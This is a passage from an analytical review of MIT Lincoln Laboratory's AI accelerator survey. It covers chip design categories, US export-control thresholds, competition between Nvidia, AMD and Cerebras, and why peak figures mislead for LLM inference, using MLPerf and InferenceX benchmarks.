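Most of the new labels are an improvement, but Qualcomm's is puzzling. The 2021 label implies that software plans the chip's work in advance, while the 2025 label implies that the hardware schedules it at run time. The 2025 paper gives no reason for the change. Syntiant's label also conflicts with the paper's text, which describes the company's chips as analog.

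MIT Lincoln Laboratory still used the older terms in its 2026 account of the survey, which lists five kinds of accelerator: CPUs, GPUs, ASICs, FPGAs and dataflow accelerators.

### How reliable the ratings are

The ratings are the team's judgments. Reuther and colleagues based the categories on published descriptions of the chips and on discussions with others at the laboratory. They give no formula for "high" or "medium", and no measurements to support the times for changing code. In the text they call GPUs the most flexible of the three main designs, but in the table they rate both GPUs and meshes "medium".

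The team could have used its own data to test the efficiency ratings, at least for peak speeds. Groq's card, at 820 TOPS and 300 watts, reaches 2.7 TOPS per watt in int8, compared with 1.6 for Nvidia's A100. This is consistent with the table, which rates tensor arrays above GPUs. Google's TPU4i fits the table less well. Its peak of about 140 TOPS at 175 watts is 0.8 TOPS per watt, roughly equal to the A100's figure in fp16 and half its figure in int8.

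Measured speeds can reverse the order. In the 2021 results for ResNet-50, Groq's card processed 72 images per second per watt of peak power, and the A100 processed 95. A few chips cannot settle the question, particularly since their manufacturing also differs. Reuther and colleagues note that Groq still used a 12-nanometer process in 2025 and often beat chips made on finer ones. But these examples do show that the table alone is not enough reason to choose a tensor array over a GPU.

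The new labels do not explain utilization any better than the old ones did. Grouped by them, the team's 2021 results show utilization of 11% to 62% for tensor arrays, 24% to 50% for meshes and 13% to 56% for GPUs, excluding the faulty Qualcomm row. These ranges largely overlap, though the sample is small and several of the figures are doubtful.

Even the numerical ranges are approximate. The H100 has 132 cores with about 128 arithmetic units each, and both numbers are above the table's ranges for a GPU. Groq's chip has over 400,000 multiply-add units, but the table's maximum of four 256-by-256 arrays comes to only 262,144. Intel's EyeQ5, a chip for cars, has the mesh label but only 26 processors, compared with hundreds in the table.

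A deeper problem is that many chips combine several designs. Nvidia's GPUs are the most important case. The 2025 table lists their tensor cores ("TensorCore") as an example of a tensor array, and these circuits supply nearly all of a modern GPU's peak speed. The survey therefore plots the speed of the tensor arrays inside the chip but labels the chip a GPU. (Google uses the same name, TensorCore, for each of the one or two large cores in a TPU.)

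Several devices with the mesh label contain tensor arrays too:

- The Texas Instruments TDA4VM, a chip for cars, gets its 8 TOPS from a matrix unit with 4,096 arithmetic units, the size of a 64 by 64 array.
- The Corsair card from the startup d-Matrix has 2,048 cores, each a 64 by 64 array that does arithmetic inside its memory.
- Tenstorrent's Wormhole has 400 small RISC-V cores. With four arithmetic units each and a 1 GHz clock, they could do about 3 trillion operations per second. A news report in the paper's references gives the Wormhole card 466 trillion in fp8, so larger matrix units must do most of the work.

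Google's chips are also hybrids. Besides its arrays, the TPU v5p has four SparseCores, which Google Cloud calls "dataflow processors". They speed up recommendation systems.

A single label cannot describe such chips well, and a buyer would find a comparison by individual features more useful. Peake compares chips by where they keep data, how the data reaches the arithmetic units, what those units look like and how the chips connect to one another. He discusses Groq's chip separately from Google's TPUs, which he groups with Amazon's Trainium as systolic arrays. The Lincoln table covers arithmetic units and scheduling but has no row for the amount or location of memory. The survey also leaves out the connections between chips because it covers single devices.

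## 2025 and 2026: which chips and companies lasted

The 127 entries on the 2025 list come from 49 companies, counting Intel's subsidiaries as part of Intel. Reuther and colleagues assign each product to a country, and the United States has 70% of the entries.

| Country | Entries | Companies with the most entries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89 | Nvidia 29, Google 10, AMD 6 |
| China | 15 | Huawei 4; Baidu, Biren, Cambricon and Moore Threads 2 each |
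| Israel | 7 | Intel's subsidiaries 5, Hailo 2 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | Graphcore 4, Arm 1 |
| France | 3 | GreenWaves 2, Kalray 1 |
| Japan | 3 | Preferred Networks 2, Toshiba 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | FuriosaAI 1, Rebellions 1 |
| Netherlands, Singapore, Taiwan | 1 each | Axelera, Canaan, Neuchips |

Nvidia makes nearly a quarter of the products on the list. Many of them are versions of the same design, such as the eight cards that use Hopper, the H100's GPU generation. Nvidia makes 29 of the 46 GPUs. Among other companies' products, microcore meshes and tensor arrays each outnumber GPUs. Reuther and colleagues were "pleasantly surprised" by the variety of designs, which comes from Nvidia's competitors.

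The list has 63 cards, 44 chips and 20 systems. Google's nine data center TPUs are listed as chips and most of their competitors as cards, which could make the TPUs look more efficient than they are.

### What the team added

Most of the important additions since 2023 are for data centers. AMD has four new cards, the MI300X, MI325X, MI350X and MI355X, which compete directly with Nvidia's. Nvidia's additions include the L4 and L40S for graphics and lower-power inference, new versions of the H100 and H200, and the B100 and B200.

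The paper calls Nvidia's B100 and B200 "Broadwell", the name of a 2014 Intel processor generation, instead of Blackwell. It also lists fp6 and fp4 arithmetic for both Hopper and Blackwell, but only Blackwell supports them, so the paper would mislead a buyer who wants to run a four-bit model on the H100, a Hopper chip.

The list includes Google's TPU5e, TPU5p, TPU6e and TPU7, of which the TPU7 is the newest. Meta has two inference chips, MTIA and MTIA2i. Meta uses them itself and does not sell either, so they are an odd fit for a survey of commercial hardware.

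Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C keep the core design of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made in Taiwan. Because of US export restrictions, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC now makes the two newer chips.

Several startups design hardware for particular kinds of inference. The Corsair card from d-Matrix is for small batches and short delays, as when a service must answer a few users quickly. FuriosaAI's RNGD has high-bandwidth memory for very large models, and each of its tensor units consists of 64 slices with separate circuits for matrix, vector and transpose operations. MN-Core2 from Preferred Networks is instead for training and also supports 64-bit floating point.

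Some entries are older than the companies' current products. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips for cars, had released its Journey 5 and Journey 6, but the list still has the Journey 2 because the company had not published peak speed and power for the newer chips. The list also includes IBM's Spyre card, which IBM did not plan to release until 2026.

### What the removals say about failure

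Reuther and colleagues remove an accelerator from the survey if its company has surpassed it with a newer one, if it is no longer available, or if it is no longer relevant. The 2025 paper explains six removals.

| Removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Untether AI | AMD took on its staff, and the company was winding down |
| Esperanto | The company was winding down, and almost all its employees had found other work |
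| AlphaICs | The company appeared to be out of business |
| Cornami | The company moved to homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted |
| AImotive | The company's product is a chip design, not a chip |
| Intel's Ponte Vecchio | Intel canceled the product line |

Only three of the six are companies that closed or were closing, so dividing removals by entries would not give a failure rate. A successful company that replaces its chip every two years would produce more removals than a failing one with a single product. For example, IBM's TrueNorth was on the 2021 list, but the 2025 list has IBM's NorthPole instead.

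The count also leaves out startups that close before publishing their chips' peak speed and power, because they never get onto the list. SambaNova, an AI chip company often grouped with Groq and Cerebras, has no entry in 2025, so the count could not include its removal either.

The team also applies the rule unevenly. Nvidia's V100 and Google's TPU1 are still on the list, though both companies surpassed them years ago. The team removed AImotive for selling a design but kept Arm's Ethos N77, which Arm also licenses as a design. A better estimate would follow each company from its first appearance and record when and why it stopped selling accelerators. The team's yearly data files would be a good start, but someone would have to research the reasons.

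Two of the departures are useful warnings to buyers that a good position on the plot does not indicate whether the maker will still support the chip in three years. Cornami, whose simulated chip was the survey's exception to the 100-watt pattern in 2020, had left the market by 2025. Intel's Ponte Vecchio joined the survey only in 2023 and was a real product, used in the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Intel canceled it, along with its planned successor, Rialto Bridge, and concentrated on its Gaudi accelerators for training.

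### Chips that Nvidia slowed down for China

Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 because it could not freely sell its best chips in China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring export licenses for the most capable AI chips. The original rule covered only chips that exceeded a speed threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

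Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing the connection. The A800 and H800 exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second but do the main AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100. The often-repeated claim that the A800 has 70% of the A100's speed fits its connection, not its peak performance. A plot of peak performance against peak power would not show the change that made the A800 legal to export.

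BIS closed this gap a year later. Its new rule, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the original criteria for chips with simpler ones. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × number of bits in the format

Vendors' TOPS figures usually include the factor of two already, so TPP is normally just TOPS times bits. The calculation uses the format that gives the highest result and excludes any gain from skipping zeros. For the A100, two formats give the same answer:

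fp16: 312 × 16 = 4,992

int8: 624 × 8 = 4,992

The threshold is a TPP of 4,800, so the A100 and the A800, which has the same arithmetic performance, both need a license. Multiplying by the number of bits cancels the gain from smaller number formats, as in Epoch AI's estimates. The rule also uses TPP per square millimeter of chip, so that a company cannot avoid the limit by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one.

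Nvidia responded with the H20, which reaches 148 TOPS in fp16. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but kept Hopper's fast memory, which does not affect TPP.

TPP is also a peak figure, like the survey's speed axis, so it does not show how fast a chip runs a real program.

BIS still uses the measure. Companies applying for a license must state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked in August 2026. The newest rule extends the idea from chips to data centers. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main changes:

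- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the parent company is based there.
- Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centers that already provide this much computing have 90 days to obtain a license.
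- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is gone. This was a plan from January 2025 for worldwide licensing, which BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce.

The H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, based on 2,000 TOPS in int8, so 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. The Lincoln laboratory's TX-GAIN has just over 600 Nvidia GPUs. The threshold is low enough to cover a single customer renting a medium-sized cluster. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The details could still change, because BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

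Nvidia no longer counts on selling data center chips to China. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from those sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Did AMD, Groq and Cerebras become serious competitors?

Reuther and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia still dominated sales but that AMD, Groq and Cerebras had become "significant competitors". Very different things have happened to the three companies since then.

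Groq stopped fitting the description within about three months. On December 24, 2025, it announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) cites a Groq investor who put the deal's value at $20 billion. *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq*, by Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, gives about the same price from a person involved in the deal.

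The license is not exclusive, and Nvidia did not buy Groq. SiliconANGLE calls such deals "reverse acquihires" and notes that they avoid the antitrust scrutiny that acquisitions often draw. The price is good evidence that the team was right about Groq's technology, but Groq is a much weaker competitor now that its founder and its president have left for Nvidia.

In January 2026 Cerebras (2026) announced that it would supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of its wafer-scale systems, starting that year. That is enough power for about 33,000 systems, not counting cooling, if each draws 23 kilowatts as the CS-2 does. The companies did not disclose the price, but TechInformed cites press reports of $10 billion or more, and Sacra's investment research page *Cerebras Systems* later put the agreement at $20 billion.

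OpenAI is paying for speed. SemiAnalysis's *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, written just before Cerebras went public in May 2026, argues that the industry had long judged chips by total throughput and overlooked how quickly they generate output for a single user. AI companies now sell faster and slower versions of the same model, and customers have been willing to pay for the faster ones.

Even so, Cerebras is tiny next to Nvidia. The table compares their latest quarters. Cerebras's "core" revenue excludes certain pass-through income and adds back the cost of warrants it gave to customers.

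| | Cerebras, core revenue | Nvidia, data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | $230.9 million | $107.6 billion |
| Growth in a year | 70% | 110% |

Nvidia earned about 466 times as much as Cerebras and grew faster, so Cerebras fell further behind over the year. Cerebras's entire $26 billion order backlog equals about three weeks of Nvidia's data center revenue. The Cerebras figures are from *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026), and Nvidia published its own results in November.

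Much of that backlog comes from OpenAI, so Cerebras depends on one customer, although it has also signed Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Microsoft. Wheatley reports that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, sees an opportunity in the high prices and long waits for GPUs. Some of the demand may therefore disappear if Nvidia catches up with its orders.

Cerebras is also selling fewer machines. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million in a year, while cloud and other services rose to $141.9 million. Two-thirds of its reported revenue now comes from services, whose customers need not supply the 23 kilowatts themselves.

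AMD has the best claim to be a significant competitor, but it needed longer than the team expected. In the 2025 paper, the team expected AMD's MI430X and MI450X in the first half of 2026, but in July AMD was only preparing to ship Helios, a complete rack of its new GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). OpenAI planned to use the racks on a massive scale through 2027. Microsoft was another early customer, according to Singal's *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (2026).

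By November AMD had racks at five large AI companies and expected deployments to rise significantly before the end of the year (Sina, *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量*, 2026). Each rack holds 72 MI455X GPUs and 31 terabytes of memory, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU (EconoTimes, *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*). AMD has also added the MI450X, a version with less memory but the same throughput (Peddie, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, 2026). The orders are substantial and come from some of the largest buyers in the industry, but most of the deliveries are still to come.

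Nvidia has shipped its new Vera Rubin NVL72, also a rack with 72 GPUs. According to secwatch.observer, it is going to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%, slightly higher than a year earlier. If AMD and Cerebras were putting real pressure on Nvidia's prices, that margin should have fallen. Nvidia expects it to drop to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, but either higher costs or competition could explain that.

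The team's judgment also left out two of Nvidia's most important rivals, Google and Amazon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October 2025 that it would expand its use of Google's TPUs to as many as one million chips. That month, Amazon opened a computing cluster for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips. The survey has more entries for Google than for AMD, Groq and Cerebras combined, not counting Groq's server and Cerebras's two older systems. The latest Amazon chip it lists is the first Trainium.

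## 2023 to 2026: generative AI and the limits of peak figures

When the survey began, a typical AI job was labeling images, and a chip's peak speed was at least a rough guide to how fast it would do the job. Peak speed is a less reliable guide for generative AI. In the 2025 paper, Reuther and colleagues explain that earlier accelerators mostly multiplied matrices by matrices. Generative models do more matrix-vector multiplication, which involves less arithmetic for each byte the chip moves, so they need high memory bandwidth. The survey does not plot memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second a device can move between its memory and its arithmetic units.

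### Why writing text keeps a fast chip waiting

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together because they are known in advance. For a 1,000-token prompt, each layer multiplies its weights by a matrix with 1,000 columns. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. For each token, each layer multiplies its weights by a single vector.

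The chip must fetch the weights from memory in both phases. During prefill, it uses each weight 1,000 times per fetch. During decode for a single user, it uses each weight for one multiply-add, then must fetch it again for the next token. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the chip must read 16 billion bytes and do 16 billion operations to generate each token, or one operation per byte. This ratio, called arithmetic intensity, is about 1,000 for the 1,000-token prompt.

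### The roofline model

Reuther and colleagues cite the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009. It gives an upper limit on a chip's speed for a particular task:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the limit slopes upward and then goes flat at the chip's peak, like the edge of a roof.

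Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in bf16, without skipping zeros, and its memory bandwidth at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At one operation per byte, the limit is

3.35 trillion × 1 = 3.35 trillion operations per second

which is 0.3% of the peak. The 8-billion-weight model could write at most 209 tokens per second for one user, whereas the peak alone would suggest about 62,000.

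Batching raises the limit, because a server that processes several requests together can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. With 16-bit weights, the number of operations per byte equals the number of requests in the batch. The H100 reaches its peak at 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte.

| Requests in the batch | Attainable TOPS | Share of peak | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each request |
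|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% | 209 | 209 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 2.7% | 1,675 | 209 |
| 64 | 214 | 22% | 13,400 | 209 |
| 256 | 858 | 87% | 53,600 | 209 |
| 512 | 989 | 100% | 61,800 | 121 |

Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the bytes the chip has to fetch, so one user's limit doubles to about 419 tokens per second even if the arithmetic gets no faster. In the survey's trend plots, smaller number formats help by speeding up the arithmetic instead.

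The table overstates the benefit of batching because the chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. The cache holds stored results for all the earlier tokens in a request. Requests cannot share it the way they share weights, and it grows as a conversation gets longer. NVIDIA (2026) describes a set of recorded AI-agent sessions in which the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Long contexts take up memory, which limits batch size, and reading them slows the generation of every token.

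In practice, larger batches slow down individual users long before the chip reaches its peak speed. In one setup in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A chatbot operator has to choose a balance between user speed and total output, and the chip's peak speed doesn't help with that choice.

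Chips with very different peaks can also be equally fast under the roofline formula. The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, has only 15% of the H100's fp16 peak but still has fast memory. Even if its bandwidth were no higher than the H100's, the two chips would have the same speed limit for any batch of up to 44 requests, although they are far apart on the survey's plot.

### A lower peak that wins

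The roofline is an upper limit, and GPUs serving one user don't get close to it. SemiAnalysis calculates the limit for a server running the language model GLM-5 on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which have a combined bandwidth of 64 trillion bytes per second. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, so the server reads about 21 billion bytes per token in a 4-bit format. Dividing the bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives a limit of 3,047 tokens per second.

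The shortfall comes from delays. Ordinary software runs thousands of kernels on the GPU one after another, and each takes time to start, finish, and write its intermediate results to main memory. With a large batch, these delays are small compared with the work, but with one user they take up most of the time. Newer GPUs do not solve the problem, because memory latency, the wait before requested data arrives, has not improved even though bandwidth has doubled or tripled with each generation.

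A program called TileRT reduces the delays by compiling all of decoding into a single kernel that stays on the GPU. Like the static scheduling of tensor arrays and microcore meshes, this approach needs considerable engineering work for every new model design. With GLM-5 in fp8, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second for one user on the eight B200s. Generating each token in that format requires reading 42 billion bytes, which limits the speed to about 1,500 tokens per second. TileRT reached about a third of that limit, but only about 0.1% of the eight GPUs' combined fp8 peak.

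In one clear case from SemiAnalysis's results, a system with a lower peak was faster than one with a higher peak. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, TileRT on the eight B200s produced 340 tokens per second for one user. That was 1.9 times the fastest earlier result, 181 tokens per second on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 newer GPUs. The rack ran in fp4, which has a higher peak than the number format used on the B200s.

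Software accounts for much of this reversal, and the GB300 might well be faster if it also ran TileRT. The order also depends on whether the buyer wants total output or speed for a single user. TileRT serves only one request at a time, for a total of 160 tokens per second per GPU, including prompt tokens. The GB300 system handled about 240 per GPU with 12 requests at once, so the ranking by peak held for total output but not for single-user speed.

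### What speed and power leave out

The roofline calculation needs one figure that is missing from the survey's plot, and a buyer of hardware for language models would need several more:

- Memory size determines whether a model fits. In fp8, GLM-5's weights take up 744 gigabytes, more than the roughly 430 gigabytes per GPU in AMD's newest racks.
- Memory bandwidth limits how fast one user gets an answer. Cerebras's CS-3 moves 21 quadrillion bytes per second, over 6,000 times as much as the H100, but its wafer holds only 44 gigabytes. According to SemiAnalysis, Cerebras can serve a 70-billion-weight model faster than any eight-GPU server.
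- Links between devices matter as soon as a model is too large for one of them, because the devices must then exchange results for every token.
- Software can change the speed of hardware that a buyer already owns. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia gained up to 1.6 times in speed from software between two rounds of tests less than six months apart.
- Price and availability decide whether the buyer can have the device at all. Meta's chips, for example, are not for sale.

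Some of these are harder to collect than others. Prices change and often depend on order size, and software has no single rating, but data sheets normally list memory size and bandwidth.

### From one device to 100,000

The survey stops at single servers, but companies train very large models on many accelerators working in step, as Reuther and colleagues acknowledge. Each device does its share of the arithmetic, all of them exchange results, and only then can the next step begin. If the exchange does not overlap with the arithmetic,

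time per step = (arithmetic time on one device ÷ number of devices) + communication time

Suppose a step takes 1,000 seconds of arithmetic on one device, and communication adds 0.1 seconds however many devices are used. On 1,000 devices, the step takes 1.1 seconds, and the devices spend 91% of that time on arithmetic. On 100,000 devices, it takes 0.11 seconds, and they spend only 9% of it on arithmetic. Replacing every chip with one twice as fast would make the smaller cluster about 80% faster and the larger one only 5% faster. Real operators lose less than this because they give large clusters more work per step and overlap communication with arithmetic. But a chip's position on the survey's plot does not show how well operators can do this with it.

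Recent tests show both good and poor scaling. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Nvidia trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 in 16 minutes on 256 of its Vera Rubin GPUs and in about four minutes on 1,024. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) gives the time for the larger run as 4.14 minutes. Four times as many GPUs made training 3.9 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 97%.

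The gains shrink at larger scales. In the previous round, the cloud company CoreWeave trained the same model in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300 GPUs, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026). A Vera Rubin GPU was at most twice as fast as a GB300 in Nvidia's comparison, so CoreWeave's system was equivalent to at least 4,096 Vera Rubin GPUs. That is at least four times the hardware of the 1,024-GPU run, but it only halved the time. Short runs probably exaggerate the problem, since fixed delays take up a larger share of a two-minute job than of one that lasts for months.

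Even MLPerf runs are smaller than the largest clusters. The biggest runs in the November 2026 round used 10,240 GPUs. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that power shortages, network congestion and communication overhead limit clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators more than GPU speed does. Companies are starting to spread these clusters over several data centers. For a cluster of this size, the survey gives little more than a minimum power draw. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts before counting processors, networks or cooling.

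### MLPerf results in 2026

MLPerf, the set of standard tests behind some of the team's 2021 utilization figures, now covers language models. Its latest round of inference tests, v6.1, came out in September 2026 with results from a record 30 organizations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). One new test times a whole system that searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Another runs a coding agent on a small local machine.

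The rules now also allow speculative decoding in two of the tests. With this method, the system predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, a single fetch of the weights yields several tokens, which partly overcomes the limit on decoding for one user.

The ranking of the chips depends on the model. HardverFokusz.hu reports that AMD's MI355X came first on DeepSeek-R1 and beat Nvidia's GB200 on Llama 2 70B, while Nvidia's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs. AMD's winning DeepSeek system had 512 GPUs and Nvidia's had 288, so that result is little help in comparing the individual chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes a similar problem in the April round, in which the chip makers chose different models, scenarios and system sizes.

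Throughput also depends on the required response speed. In the April round, NVIDIA lists 2.5 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 when the system could answer in any order, 1.6 million when requests arrived at random times, and 250,634 under the strict time limits of the interactive test. These results may come from systems of different sizes, but a tenfold drop is consistent with the throughput lost by using small batches.

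The September announcement has no energy or price figures, as Digital Matters notes. A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, does list power. It sends coding and business tasks to a language model through the same kind of connection that a customer's software would use. NVIDIA gives these November results for Kimi K3, a large open model, with both systems delivering at least 50 tokens per second to each user:

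| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power, kilowatts | 100.89 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Each Vera Rubin GPU served 32 requests about as fast as each GB300 GPU served one. This made the newer system 11 times as efficient, although MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, had verified only the GB300 result. The power figures show how much power was set aside for each system, so they are closer to the survey's peak power figures than to measured power use.

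Other tests give very different ratios for the same two products:

| Test | Vera Rubin compared with GB300 |
|---|---|
| MLPerf Training v6.1, speed per GPU | up to 2 times |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, speed | 1.95 times |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, Kimi K3, tokens per kilowatt | 11 times |
| Nvidia's own test on coding agents, tokens per megawatt | up to 30 times |

The last figure comes from *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), and Nvidia had a strong incentive to pick a task that suits its new product. But the ratios can all be correct, because training in large batches and serving long conversations at a guaranteed speed strain different parts of the machine. Any single ratio of peak speeds would be badly wrong for at least one of these uses.

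### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs an open alternative to MLPerf called InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presents repeated testing as InferenceX's main advance over one-time benchmarks. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the firm reruns a test when its software or setup changes. Every result links to a public script and log, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat it. This openness is valuable because chip makers enter their own results in MLPerf and can tune their software for the benchmark.

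Some of the tests use prompts and answers of fixed length. Another, AgentX, imitates recorded sessions of coding agents. The text is artificial, but its length, pauses and use of helper agents follow the recordings. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes. Nvidia maintains the open-source tool that generates the requests.

SemiAnalysis compares the GB300 with AMD's MI355X on GLM 5.3 in fp4, at three speeds for each user:

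| Tokens per second, each user | GB300, tokens per second per chip | MI355X, tokens per second per chip | GB300, dollars per million tokens | MI355X, dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 17,187 | 9,599 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| 177 | 9,535 | 5,720 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| 224 | 5,558 | 4,325 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

The GB300's lead per chip falls from 79% to 29% as the required speed rises, and at the highest speed AMD's chip is cheaper. The totals are far higher than in MLPerf Endpoints, probably because they include prompt tokens, most of which the system reads from a cache instead of reprocessing.

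Software settings can also change which chip is cheaper. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD objects that Nvidia's comparison, based on InferenceX data from March, used fp4 and predicted three extra tokens at a time, whereas AMD's default was one. AMD says the MI355X costs less at 60 or more tokens per second per user when both chips use fp8 and predict no extra tokens. Its objection to the settings is reasonable, but its own comparison turns off extra-token prediction, which it admits is useful. A fairer test would let each chip use its best settings for the same accuracy.

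Measured benchmarks improve on the survey more for speed than for power. Dividing SemiAnalysis's tokens per second per chip by its tokens per second per megawatt gives 2.12 kilowatts for each GB300 and 2.09 for each MI355X at all three speeds. Measured power would vary somewhat with load, so these must be fixed allowances. The MLPerf Endpoints entry implies 1.25 kilowatts for each GB300 GPU. SemiAnalysis does record chip power during its runs, but readers comparing published efficiency figures still have to check what each power figure covers, just as they do with the survey, where it may be a chip, a card or a system.

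### The case for peak figures

Reuther and colleagues reply that peak speed and peak power are the most effective figures for sorting devices by use. The main advantage of peak figures is that they are available for more hardware. Their 2025 list has 127 entries from 49 companies, while InferenceX lists 14 accelerators from four. taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that the accelerators in MLPerf's April inference round came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. Google did not enter its current chip, although Google (2026) published training results for it in November. A survey limited to benchmarked hardware would omit most of the startups and nearly all the small devices that the laboratory's sponsors need for aircraft and vehicles.

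MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* lists separate MLPerf tests for tiny, mobile, edge and automotive hardware, but no single test covers both a chip that listens for a wake word and a server that runs Kimi K3. With peak figures, both fit on one plot. A peak figure is also available as soon as the maker publishes it, and software updates don't make it out of date. Since no software can push a chip past its true peak, a buyer can safely reject a device whose peak is too low for the job.

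The survey's sorting of accelerators still works for generative AI. An H100 that serves one user at 0.3% of its peak performance is still a data center card, because it is classified by power draw. The memory limit that holds it below its peak also applies to competing GPUs.

The reply is a good defense of using peak figures instead of benchmarks, but it does not justify leaving out memory bandwidth. Makers of data center accelerators usually publish bandwidth along with peak speed, so the team could add it without testing anything. Readers could then apply the roofline formula to most of the data center devices on the list and see which suit a chatbot with few users and which suit large batches.

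## What the team said in 2026 and how the survey informs purchases

In 2026 the laboratory published an article about the survey for general readers. The article was on its website by the end of August, and MIT News ran it on October 6. Most of it describes how the team works, but Reuther also says the survey has helped government officials make better purchases.

### How the team finds new chips

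Wahl reports that Reuther runs daily news and citation searches for trade press articles, company announcements and industry presentations. The team also asks colleagues elsewhere in the laboratory, including those who work on surveillance and tactical systems, how accelerators support their research.

Reuther is still surprised that another five to ten startups get funding and release accelerators each year. At that rate, 40 to 80 would have appeared since 2018. The 2025 list has 49 companies, including large ones such as Nvidia and Google, so many of the startups must have dropped off the list or never been on it. Reuther told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that six more startups had announced their first accelerators in the past few months, and that he plans to continue the survey for the foreseeable future.

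The survey does not appear to have a 2026 edition yet. The account counts six papers, and the newest figures on the team's data page are from 2025. The team usually presents its work in September at the IEEE's High Performance Extreme Computing conference, but in August the conference's *HPEC 2026 Agenda* still read "To be announced". The team skipped 2024, so a year without a paper would not be unusual.

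### How the account compares with the papers

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account matches the 2022 paper in attributing the speed gains to denser transistors and lower numerical precision, but it describes the 2025 paper less accurately. According to the laboratory, the team analyzed how adding components, such as more cores or "parallel performance", would change a system. Reuther and colleagues actually sorted existing processors into seven types and rated each type. They did not work out the effect of adding cores to a design. Parallel performance is one of the ratings in their table, not a component.

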